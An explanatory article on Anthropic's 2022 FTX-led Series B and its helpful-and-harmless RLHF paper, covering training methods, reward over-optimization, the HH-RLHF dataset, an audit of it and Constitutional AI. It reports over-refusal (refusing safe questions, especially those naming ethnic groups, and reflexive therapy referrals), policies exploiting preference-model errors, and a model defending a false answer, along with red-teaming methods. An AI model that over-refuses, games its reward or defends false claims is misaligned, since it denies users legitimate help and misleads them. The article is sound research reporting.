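# Anthropic in April 2022: the helpful and harmless assistant paper and the FTX-led Series B

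## Anthropic in spring 2022 and the money behind it

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the Claude models. By November 2026, when it first sold shares to the public, it was one of the most valuable companies in the world. In the spring of 2022 it had about 40 employees and no product on the market. On April 12 its researchers published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper on how to turn a language model into a chat assistant. On April 29 the company announced a $580 million investment round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

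A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It can write whole pages by predicting one word after another. But nothing in that training makes it answer a question truthfully or refuse a dangerous request.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a second stage of training meant to supply what is missing. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a separate model learns from their choices to predict which answers people will prefer. Further training then makes the language model more likely to give answers that the separate model scores highly.

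### The company and its first backers

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had led the OpenAI project that built GPT-3, a language model that cost tens of millions of dollars and used more than half of the company's computing power. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile based on interviews with Amodei and many colleagues and competitors, Amodei's circle fell out with OpenAI's leaders over issues including when to release models and how the company should present itself. Amodei left in December 2020 with his sister Daniela, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and a handful of others. They had some experience with RLHF, which Amodei had helped pioneer and OpenAI had used on GPT-3's predecessor.

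Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) gives 2020, the year of the break with OpenAI, and an EA Forum entry gives May 2021. The staff worked over Zoom at first, and later 15 to 20 of them met for weekly lunches in a San Francisco park, bringing their own chairs. According to Big Technology, Anthropic planned to build leading language models, adopt safety practices that would pressure competitors to do the same, and publish what it learned except for the core technical details of its models.

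That plan needed a lot of money, and ordinary venture capital was hard to get. Anjney Midha, an early investor, recalled taking the company to 22 investment firms in 2021 and being rejected by 21, according to *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (roughly, "the most regrettable investment in history"), a 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, did invest. He told Big Technology that at such an early stage an investor has "essentially no data" and can only judge the people.

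Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 in its Series A, its first large sale of shares. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. The other investors included Eric Schmidt, Dustin Moskovitz (a co-founder of Facebook), James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which has since renamed itself Polaris Ventures.

Several of these people had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good. Many members prioritize preventing catastrophes that could end humanity, and count advanced AI among the possible causes. The movement also had a personal link to Anthropic, since Dario Amodei had once been roommates with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's largest funders (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic promised to study the dangers of AI while building it, which appealed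 to investors with ties to the movement for reasons that had little to do with revenue.

Bankman-Fried belonged to the same movement and had far more money to spend. He studied physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at the trading firm Jane Street, and in 2017 founded Alameda Research, a firm that profited from differences in cryptocurrency prices between markets. Two years later he started FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies. Investors valued FTX at $32 billion at its peak. He said publicly that he was making money to give it away, and he backed several efforts to reduce the risk from AI.

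FTX and Alameda were supposed to be separate companies. Prosecutors argued at trial that Bankman-Fried directed FTX customers' deposits through Alameda, and the jury found him guilty on all seven counts, according to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive, which hosts the transcript. Prosecutors found that the money for Anthropic also came from FTX's customers.

In November 2026, *The New York Times* published an account of how Sam Bankman-Fried and Amodei met. According to Grigera Naón's (2026) retelling in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, the two men moved in the same technology circles and shared a worry about powerful AI, and mutual acquaintances introduced them shortly after Amodei left OpenAI.

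### Six months between payment and announcement

The public learned of the investment in April 2022, but Bankman-Fried's companies had paid for their shares well before that.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | Dario Amodei and colleagues leave OpenAI |
| Early 2021 | They found Anthropic |
| May 2021 | Anthropic raises $124 million in its Series A |
| October 2021 | An Alameda subsidiary pays $500 million for Anthropic shares |
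| 12 April 2022 | Anthropic's researchers publish the helpful and harmless assistant paper |
| 29 April 2022 | Anthropic announces the $580 million Series B |

The October date comes from coverage of FTX's bankruptcy. In February 2024 the administrators of the bankrupt companies asked a Delaware court for permission to sell the shares. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reported on their motion and said the subsidiary paid in October 2021. The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic* gave the same month, and the "late 2021" in the *Times* account is consistent with both.

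Bankman-Fried paid for his shares about six months before the paper came out, so the paper cannot have persuaded him to invest. Some of the $500 million may well have paid for the paper's experiments, though, because training large models is expensive and Anthropic had announced only $124 million of other funding by then. This is an inference from the dates, since Anthropic did not itemise its spending when it announced the round.

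### What Anthropic announced

The announcement of 29 April named six investors in the Series B, Anthropic's second large sale of shares. Bankman-Fried, who led the round, was a new investor. So were two people who worked for him, Caroline Ellison, co-chief executive of Alameda, and Nishad Singh, head of engineering at FTX. The other three, Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, had taken part in the Series A.

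Anthropic said the money would help it build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying and improving the safety of models that need a lot of computing power. It reasoned that some abilities and faults appear suddenly as models grow, so researchers who work only with small models will miss them. Amodei spoke of exploring the predictable effects of scale while watching for the unpredictable ones. The same infrastructure would also be useful for training more capable models, and Anthropic did not distinguish between the two uses in its announcement.

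As an example of such infrastructure, SiliconANGLE cited the supercomputer Microsoft had provided for OpenAI, which had 10,000 graphics processors. Google owned DeepMind, the other leading laboratory. Anthropic had no cloud company backing it in 2022, so an investment of this size was worth more to it than it would have been to either competitor.

Anthropic mentioned the new paper briefly, among other research. It wrote that it had developed basic techniques for making language models more "helpful and harmless", had followed these up with reinforcement learning, and had released a dataset so that other laboratories could train models that better fit human preferences. It listed this work after its progress in interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model. It did not mention a forthcoming product, although Amodei referred to assembling the pieces of "usable, integrated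 AI systems".

### The price

Anthropic did not publish a valuation, but FTX's bankruptcy made it possible to estimate one. Big Technology gave the stake as 13.56% of the company, bought for a reported $500 million, which implies a valuation of about $3.7 billion. Huxiu, citing bankruptcy court documents, put the holding at 44,539,240 shares, or about $11.23 a share.

A commenter in the online discussion *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic?* cited a press report that valued Anthropic at $4 billion in the round, which allows a rough check. At that price, $500 million would have bought 12.5%, about one percentage point less than the stake on record. The gap could come from a journalist's rounding or from a different way of counting shares, such as including or excluding those promised to employees.

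If the whole $500 million went into the Series B, Bankman-Fried's side supplied about 86% of that round and about 71% of the $704 million Anthropic had announced across its two rounds. It appears that the whole sum did go into the Series B, since the court documents describe the shares as Series B preferred stock, according to Huxiu, and $500 million could not have fit within the $124 million Series A. Anthropic didn't say how much each investor contributed to the other $80 million. Ellison and Singh were among the other five investors, so people around FTX may have supplied somewhat more than 86% of the round.

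### The shares and the votes

An Alameda company was the formal owner of what people usually call "FTX's stake". Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), the contract under which the administrators began selling the shares, lists the seller as a Delaware company formerly named Alameda Research Ventures LLC. Outsiders did not know this when FTX failed. One participant in the online discussion guessed that Bankman-Fried held the shares himself, and another wondered whether their eventual owner would get a seat on Anthropic's board.

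Amodei told Big Technology that Bankman-Fried had seemed a good fit because he expected rapid progress in AI and cared about safety. But Bankman-Fried had also shown enough red flags, Amodei said, that Anthropic kept him off the board and gave him non-voting shares. Amodei said his conduct then turned out to be "much, much, much more extreme and bad than I ever imagined".

Amodei was speaking in 2025, well after the conviction, when he had good reason to stress the company's caution. He also did not say what the red flags were, or why they were serious enough to withhold votes but not to refuse the money. Still, the limits he described were significant. Owners of preferred shares are paid before ordinary shareholders if a company is sold or wound up, and in most startups they can also vote. Investors in a round often have the right to approve or block certain decisions as a group. With voting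 rights, a holder of about 86% of the Series B shares would have controlled any such vote alone, even with less than 14% of the company.

Anthropic continued to sell non-voting shares to large backers. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners".

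## How the assistant was trained and what the tests showed

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues taught a language model to act as if it had been given a helpful prompt, then trained it with RLHF. A separate model, which they called a preference model, learned from people's choices. They trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the last. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and models with more of them are usually more capable.

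### The training steps

A plain language model may respond to a question with more questions, because questions often come in lists on the web. A prompt can fix much of this, so the researchers wrote sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and placed them before the user's text. To get the same effect without the prompt, they used a method called context distillation. They put the prompt in front of many passages, half from ordinary training text and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. At each point in these passages, they recorded the 52-billion-parameter model's 50 most likely next words and their probabilities. Then they trained models of every size to reproduce those probabilities without the prompt.

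Crowdworkers then talked with the 52-billion-parameter version. Most worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the rest through the freelancing site Upwork. At each turn, a worker typed a message, saw two answers, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there. The researchers let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. They discarded choices that workers marked as very weak preferences and counted all the others equally. The first batch contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness, and the team collected a separate set for harmlessness.

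The preference model also began as a language model. It trained on ranked material from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before it saw the crowdworkers' choices. It reads a whole conversation and gives the last answer a score. A score means nothing alone, but the difference between two scores gives a prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, exp is the exponential function, and P is the predicted probability that a person will choose A. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores one point higher, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so P is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A two-point lead gives 88%. One point equals about 174 points on the Elo scale, the chess rating system the researchers used to rank their models.

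The preference model's predictions matched people's actual choices well when it was trained and tested only on helpfulness data. It could still be badly wrong about unfamiliar answers. In one test, the user asked how American presidential elections work. One answer admitted ignorance, and the other gave a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The preference model strongly favored the fluent one.

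The last stage used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy, meaning the language model in training, writes an answer to a prompt and the preference model scores it. PPO then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, and limits how much any one update can change it. The researchers used 137,000 prompts from their existing data and 369,000 more that a language model wrote in imitation of good human ones. The reward for each answer was:

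total reward = preference score − 0.001 × D_KL(policy ‖ initial policy)

D_KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the initial one. To estimate it, researchers sample answers from the trained policy, calculate how much more probable each is under that policy than under the initial one, on a logarithmic scale, and take the average. It is zero if training has changed nothing. Subtracting it discourages the policy from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. The strength of this penalty is set by the coefficient 0.001. Since the divergence typically stayed below 100, the penalty typically lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, about the difference between a 50% and a 52.5% chance of being preferred. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

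### Testing for over-optimization

Training a policy to raise its score from a preference model also rewards it for answers the model overrates. If the preference model overrates confident answers, the policy will become more confident whether or not it is right. Crowdworkers can check for this by comparing copies of the policy saved at different points in training, but that is slow and expensive.

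The researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They optimized the policy against one model and graded it with the other. The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the model used for grading, so part of the later improvement in the training score came from the policy exploiting that model's errors. Larger preference models were less prone to this than small ones.

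This test misses any mistake that both preference models share, and they may share some because the same workers supplied the data for both. The team also collected some direct comparisons from crowdworkers for its final models, and these showed less improvement than the preference model had predicted. Much of the gap arose because in training the policy wrote one answer at the end of an existing conversation, whereas the crowdworkers' conversations also included its earlier answers.

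Six months later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the problem at OpenAI with a model in place of the human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 comparisons. Preference models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters then learned from its labels. Because the researchers could ask the gold model to grade any answer, they could see exactly where the learned score and the true one separated. The true score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they found that it followed this curve:

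R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

R is the gain in the true score and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α determines the early gains, and β determines how quickly over-optimization reduces them. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), so a smaller β allows more training before the true score starts to fall. Larger preference models had a smaller β, which agrees with Anthropic's finding.

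Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty worked like stopping the training early and did not improve the true score at any given divergence. That supports the Anthropic team's doubts about the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warned that the result might depend on their training settings. Their gold model also leaves out the errors real people sometimes make by choosing answers that only look good.

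The problem also occurs without a separate preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train the policy directly on people's choices.

### Why reward rose with the square root of KL divergence

The Anthropic team found that, for much of training, the preference score rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. Doubling the gain in score therefore required about four times the KL divergence.

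They explained this by considering a very small change to the policy, of size δ. The initial policy was not trained to earn this reward, so some small changes will improve its score in proportion to δ. The KL divergence starts at zero, its lowest possible value, and a smooth curve is flat at its lowest point, so the divergence grows in proportion to δ². The score therefore grows with the square root of the divergence.

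Bai and colleagues took the straight line as a sign that most of the training involved small changes in this sense. They speculated that such training brings out behavior the model is already capable of, and that new skills might appear as departures from the line. They also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward.

Later work supports parts of this. Gao and colleagues saw roughly the same straight line in the learned score even as the true score bent downward, so the line is weak evidence that people would like the answers. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proved that a square-root upper limit exists if extremely high rewards are rare enough among the initial model's answers.

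In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) then showed that the exact gain from perfect optimization is the strength of the KL penalty times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences between the two models in each direction. They present this as disproving the square-root rule. But when the change is small, the two divergences are almost equal and the exact formula reduces to a square root. Anthropic's explanation covered only small changes, so the result doesn't contradict it. In their experiments, PPO fell well short of the limit, while the simpler method of generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one came close to it.

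The amount of human data also matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. They tested how reward depends on M using 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a large model as the judge, and the formula fit closely. Where data is the limit, the simplest form of the formula implies that doubling Anthropic's 44,000 comparisons would raise the achievable reward by only about 3%.

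The theory assumes, however, that researchers choose which answers to compare without using anything they have learned about their quality. Anthropic did the opposite.

### Weekly retraining

The preference model was least reliable at high scores, because its data contained few answers that good. To collect better ones, the team had crowdworkers compare answers from their best policy. They added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new preference model and then a new policy, and repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks. They called this "online" training, though they retrained the models from scratch each time. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike, so they deployed several versions at once to keep the data varied.

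This produced 22,000 comparisons. An intermediate batch of 52,000 helpfulness comparisons came from a model that usually generated 16 answers and showed the one its preference model scored highest.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online models, but those models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To rule out these explanations, the team ran a controlled test. They trained one policy on the 44,000 early comparisons and another on a mix of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three batches. Both policies used the same settings and were trained only for helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mix.

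So better data helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. The test does not show how much of the benefit came from weekly retraining, since a third of the mix came from the intermediate batch. Bai and colleagues also noted that their crowdworkers probably became more skilled during the project, which would have improved the later data regardless of the model.

Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds of retraining adds β × d × log k to the final true score. Because the gain is logarithmic, going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) fit that pattern. Over-optimization shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three.

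Retraining can also go wrong. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) reports that, in small-scale experiments, policies ended up far from the best result when the preference model was too small, and that keeping all the earlier data helped substantially. Anthropic had kept its old comparisons and used large preference models.

### Did the training cost the models any ability?

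OpenAI had published a similar method a month earlier. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with the help of 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, a step Anthropic skipped, and then ranked the model's own answers. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Amanda Askell, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, worked on both this paper and Anthropic's.

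InstructGPT got worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original next-word training into the reinforcement learning.

Anthropic did not use that mixing, and its results depended on model size. The small models got worse at question answering, common sense and story completion. The 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on every test except trivia when given no worked examples, and did about as well as before when given some. The researchers concluded that for large models, alignment training had "essentially no cost to performance". They noted that nearly all their human data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, and so may have suited the large models best.

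Programming showed the same pattern. The team gave models already trained on Python code the usual conversational training, which contained almost no code. The large models got better at writing short programs, but a prompt with a few sample conversations, including some coding examples, worked slightly better than reinforcement learning. The training also did not help the models write correct code when the prompt contained buggy code.

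Research in 2025 and 2026 has found costs in some cases and none in others:

| Source | Kind of training | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety Tax* (2025) | Safety training after reasoning training | Reasoning got worse |
| *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) | Alignment material added to early training | Average scores fell 2 to 4 percentage points |
| *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) | Reinforcement learning with 5% alignment data | Equal or better on every test |
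| *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) | Direct training on preferences, without reinforcement learning | From no detectable loss to a 30-point drop, depending on the task |

The third of these is closest to Anthropic's method. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult programming test, was 30.5%, compared with 23.4% for a model that had the same amount of computing power. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and says the available remedies still leave a slight loss.

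Anthropic's large models may have lost so little because reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on new tasks and found that models forgot more the further they moved from their starting point, measured by KL divergence, and that reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to that point. This may apply to Anthropic's policies, which learned from their own answers and never imitated human-written ones, but nobody has tested it on the 2022 models.

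### What the human judgments were worth

The team also compared its assistant with professional writers, whom it hired to compose model conversations. The assistant answered the same prompts, and crowdworkers preferred its answers to the writers' about 56% of the time.

Bai and colleagues urged caution about this result. Many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions", and the researchers expected that they could easily find questions that people would answer better. The assistant could also fail at very simple questions. When asked whether five is greater than seven, it said yes, and when a researcher objected, it made up a distinction to defend its answer.

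Crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of labels, when two people choosing at random would agree on half. The researchers suspected that their sample of about 320 comparisons was unrepresentative, but they still called the agreement poor compared with similar projects. They had not expected workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers with broken web links. Training does not discourage mistakes that are too subtle for the workers to notice.

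The researchers also worried that their methods aligned models only "on the surface", and that harmful tendencies might still emerge in less obvious situations. They had some evidence for this. After training, the models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group tested, but their associations between gender and occupation closely followed those of the original language models. The team could not tell whether this was a limit of RLHF in general or of the data they collected.

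## The released data and the conflict between helpful and harmless

Anthropic's crowdworkers made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues collected them in three batches, using better models as the project went on:

| Batch | Model that wrote the answers | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Model trained to act as if it had a helpful prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
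| Second | Model that showed only its highest-scoring answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Third | Models retrained roughly every week | 22,000 | 0 |

Almost all the harmlessness data therefore came from the earliest model, which had not yet learned anything from people's choices.

The team hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", but when it reviewed its workforce, roughly 20 people, its most prolific Mechanical Turk workers, had produced about 80% of the data. The team judged these workers by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, on the theory that people who wrote well would also choose well.

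For helpfulness, workers asked the model for help with questions, writing or plans, and picked the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they did red-teaming, which means trying to get a model to behave badly in order to find its faults. They might ask for help with a bank robbery or try to provoke abusive language, and they picked the worse of two answers. Bai and colleagues let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, because they wanted to test a training method and did not want to prescribe values.

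### Why the models learned to refuse

In red-teaming, workers picked the worse answer, and the conversation continued from their choice. This let them lead the model further into bad behavior and expose more of its faults. In early versions of the task, the team asked workers to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful answer. Some workers found this confusing and made mistakes.

For training, the team counted the answer the worker did not pick as the better one. Suppose a worker asks how to rob a bank and gets one detailed plan and one vague plan. The worker picks the detailed plan, and the vague plan enters the data as the preferred answer. The conversation then continues from the detailed plan. Because the assistant is already helping with the robbery, its next two answers will probably be bad as well. Turns after the first therefore gave the models almost no chance to learn what a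 thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like.

A preference model can learn from such pairs what to avoid, but not how to recognize an excellent reply. A flat "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very high score. The policy can also learn this reply easily, because it only has to detect that a request is harmful. In a separate experiment, Bai and colleagues used the internal activity of their smallest model to tell red-teaming prompts from ordinary ones. Given a random prompt of each kind, the method could identify the red-teaming one about 86% of the time after training on only ten red-teaming examples.

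Reinforcement learning then pushed the policy toward refusal. Early in the project, the policy's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the data, while its helpfulness scores were still ordinary. Many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. They told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy or other professional help.

The team wanted a model that would act as what it called a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps trying to talk the user out of it. More data of the same kind would not have produced one, since a model that already refuses everything harmful has little left to learn from such data. The team partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. It also planned to have workers pick the best answer in future, and advised other researchers to do the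 same.

### How strong the conflict was

To measure the conflict, the team trained preference models on 11 mixtures of the data, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Each mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so the amount of data could not explain differences in the results. Models trained on only one kind of data did far worse on the other than the 50% expected from guessing, because they had learned preferences that were often wrong there. For example, a model trained only for helpfulness will favor the detailed robbery plan.

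Mixtures of the two worked much better, especially in large models. The team also varied how much each kind of mistake counted in training:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

λ sets the weight on harmlessness in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest preference model but by only 1.5% in the largest. Bai and colleagues suggested that large models may be better at identifying the kind of request and then applying the right standard.

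These figures describe the preference models, but the finished assistants showed the conflict too. Crowdworkers found assistants trained only for helpfulness more helpful, but also much easier to lead into harmful behavior. In comparisons with professional writers, however, the helpful-only assistant did worse, beating them 51% of the time, while the helpful-and-harmless one beat them 56% of the time. The researchers suspected this was because the writers' prompts were unlike the usual conversations.

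Bai and colleagues believed the conflict was real and that caution might reduce performance at the margin, though they noted that the conflict weakened as preference models grew. They also thought their data collection method had made the conflict worse. Their experiments could not show how much of the conflict came from that method, because they had used it to collect all of their harmlessness data.

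### The case for releasing it

Anthropic released the helpfulness comparisons with the April paper, in a public repository called HH-RLHF, and promised to release the harmlessness data later. In the paper, Bai and colleagues argued that researchers alone should not decide how AI systems behave. They suggested that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a high-quality dataset of human preferences and involve a wider group of people in its decisions. They also worried that companies would keep such data secret to protect a commercial advantage, making their safety claims harder for others to check. They concluded that alignment data should be kept separate from commercial data and shared openly.

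Anthropic wrote that language models could be used for harm but that "no such argument can be made for alignment data". That was too strong because, as the company itself noted a page later, anyone who can train a model to be harmless can "flip the sign" and train it to be harmful. Researchers working with GPT-2 had once done something similar by accident, when a bug reversed their reward.

Anthropic treated the risk more seriously in August 2022, when it added 38,961 red-team conversations to the repository. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) gave arguments for and against releasing them. Their first argument against was that people could use the data to train harmful models. In favor, they noted that other researchers could use it to build safety filters and automated red-teaming, and that few could afford to collect their own. Paying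 crowdworkers had cost at least $60,000, and the researchers estimated that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold.

In the documentation, the team warned that the data includes discriminatory language and discussions of abuse, violence and self-harm, and told users not to train more harmful models with it. The team removed conversations that appeared to contain personal information but warned that some might remain. Anthropic said it would host the dataset but not maintain it, and planned no corrections.

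The red-team data also came from a narrow group. About 50 of the 324 workers carried out roughly 80% of the attacks, and 94 of the 115 who answered a survey described themselves as white.

Ganguli and colleagues used the conversations to compare ways of making models safer. Models trained with RLHF became harder to red-team as they got larger, while the other kinds showed no such trend. Models that wrote 16 answers and showed only the least harmful were the hardest to red-team at any size, but they tended to avoid harm by being evasive.

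### What other researchers did with the data

By late 2024, the April paper had been cited more than 1,000 times, and developers had used HH-RLHF to train more than 200 models, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024), an independent audit of the dataset. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers citing Anthropic's work and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset as a benchmark for preference-learning methods or cited the paper as background.

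One such method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on people's choices. Its inventors tested it on HH-RLHF, and Chehbouni and colleagues chose DPO for their experiments because of its reported results on this data. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) used the red-team conversations as one of two main datasets for studying categories of risk, and found that only 742 of them had topic labels written by people.

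Google DeepMind and Meta also trained models to be both helpful and harmless. Chehbouni and colleagues describe HH-RLHF as the first open dataset to put those two goals into practice. That makes it a plausible influence on Gemini and Llama 2, but similar goals do not show that either company trained on Anthropic's data.

The auditors then looked at what the harmlessness data contained. They read a random 10% of its roughly 42,000 preferred conversations and sorted them into three groups:

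- In 11.8%, the assistant refused for a good reason or explained the problem helpfully.
- In 44.5%, it was harmless only because it failed, for instance by writing nonsense, repeating the question or not understanding it.
- In 43.7%, the preferred answer was itself harmful, and the worker had merely judged the other one to be worse.

The third group is to be expected when workers pick the worse answer and training treats the other as good. The second probably arose partly because an early model wrote most of the answers. The auditors labeled the conversations themselves, and only once each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But good answers would still be in the minority even if the error were large.

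The workers also had very different ideas of harm. Some asked about violent crimes, while others asked what the model would write in alphabet soup. The dataset does not mark how serious each request is, so a model trained on it gives them all the same weight.

To see what models learn from this data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models that had little safety training. They used the helpfulness data alone, the full dataset, and a filtered version that excluded prompts containing any of 50 terms for groups of people, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested the resulting models on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe questions designed to detect excessive refusal.

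| Model | Training data | Refused safe questions | Refused unsafe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
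| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The harmlessness data made the models refuse more unsafe questions, but also many safe ones. When the auditors put different group names into safe questions, GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of those mentioning African Americans and 88% of those mentioning Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-teaming prompts, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness prompts. The models may have learned to treat some of these words as signs of danger. Filtering them out reduced refusals of safe questions in two of the three models, which lends this explanation some support.

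The auditors identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a confused apology counted as a refusal. Their models also had fewer than 3 billion parameters. Anthropic had found that larger preference models handle helpfulness and harmlessness together better, so a larger assistant might refuse fewer safe questions after the same training.

Chehbouni and colleagues also objected to how the field discusses the conflict. Half of the papers they surveyed mentioned a trade-off or an alignment tax, and they found that researchers had come to treat it as an unavoidable consequence of making models safe. Some requests force a choice between helpfulness and harmlessness, such as a request for instructions on how to kill someone. But refusing a harmless question because it mentions an ethnic group is a mistake, and Chehbouni and colleagues blamed such mistakes on poor data and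 oversimplified goals.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic had already changed its own method by then. In December 2022, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human judgments of harm with judgments by a language model. According to the paper, the first assistant was evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The new aim was to train an assistant that would always engage and explain its objections. The new method kept the April paper's human judgments of helpfulness, its training procedure and many of its red-team prompts.

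The "constitution" was a set of 16 short principles. One told the model to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers applied the principles in two stages:

1. They gave red-team prompts to an assistant trained only to be helpful, which often gave harmful answers. They asked it to criticize its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite it, and repeated this four times. They then trained a fresh language model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
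2. They had this new model write two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate language model judged which was better under a randomly chosen principle. These 182,831 judgments, together with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a preference model, and reinforcement learning followed as before.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the helpful-only assistant recommends an app. In the rewritten answer, the assistant explains that this would invade the neighbor's privacy and might get the user into legal trouble. The rewritten answer is close to what the "hostage negotiator" of the April paper would give.

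Crowdworkers found the new assistants less harmful than the old ones at a given level of helpfulness, and the researchers reported that the new assistants were "virtually never evasive". But a model now judged harm instead of people, and the new principles did not favor evasion as the old human data had. The researchers did not collect new human judgments that rewarded thoughtful refusals, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from using AI judges.

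The researchers also changed their tests by telling crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under this rule, the old helpful-and-harmless assistant lost much of its lead in harmlessness over the helpful-only one. The researchers attributed this mainly to the new instructions, although they had also hired different workers. The result suggests that some of the conflict measured in April depended on how people graded evasion.

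The new method could also produce stock answers. With too much training, assistants became harsh or added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to red-team prompts. The researchers reduced this by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction and by training on the judge's probabilities instead of all-or-nothing choices.

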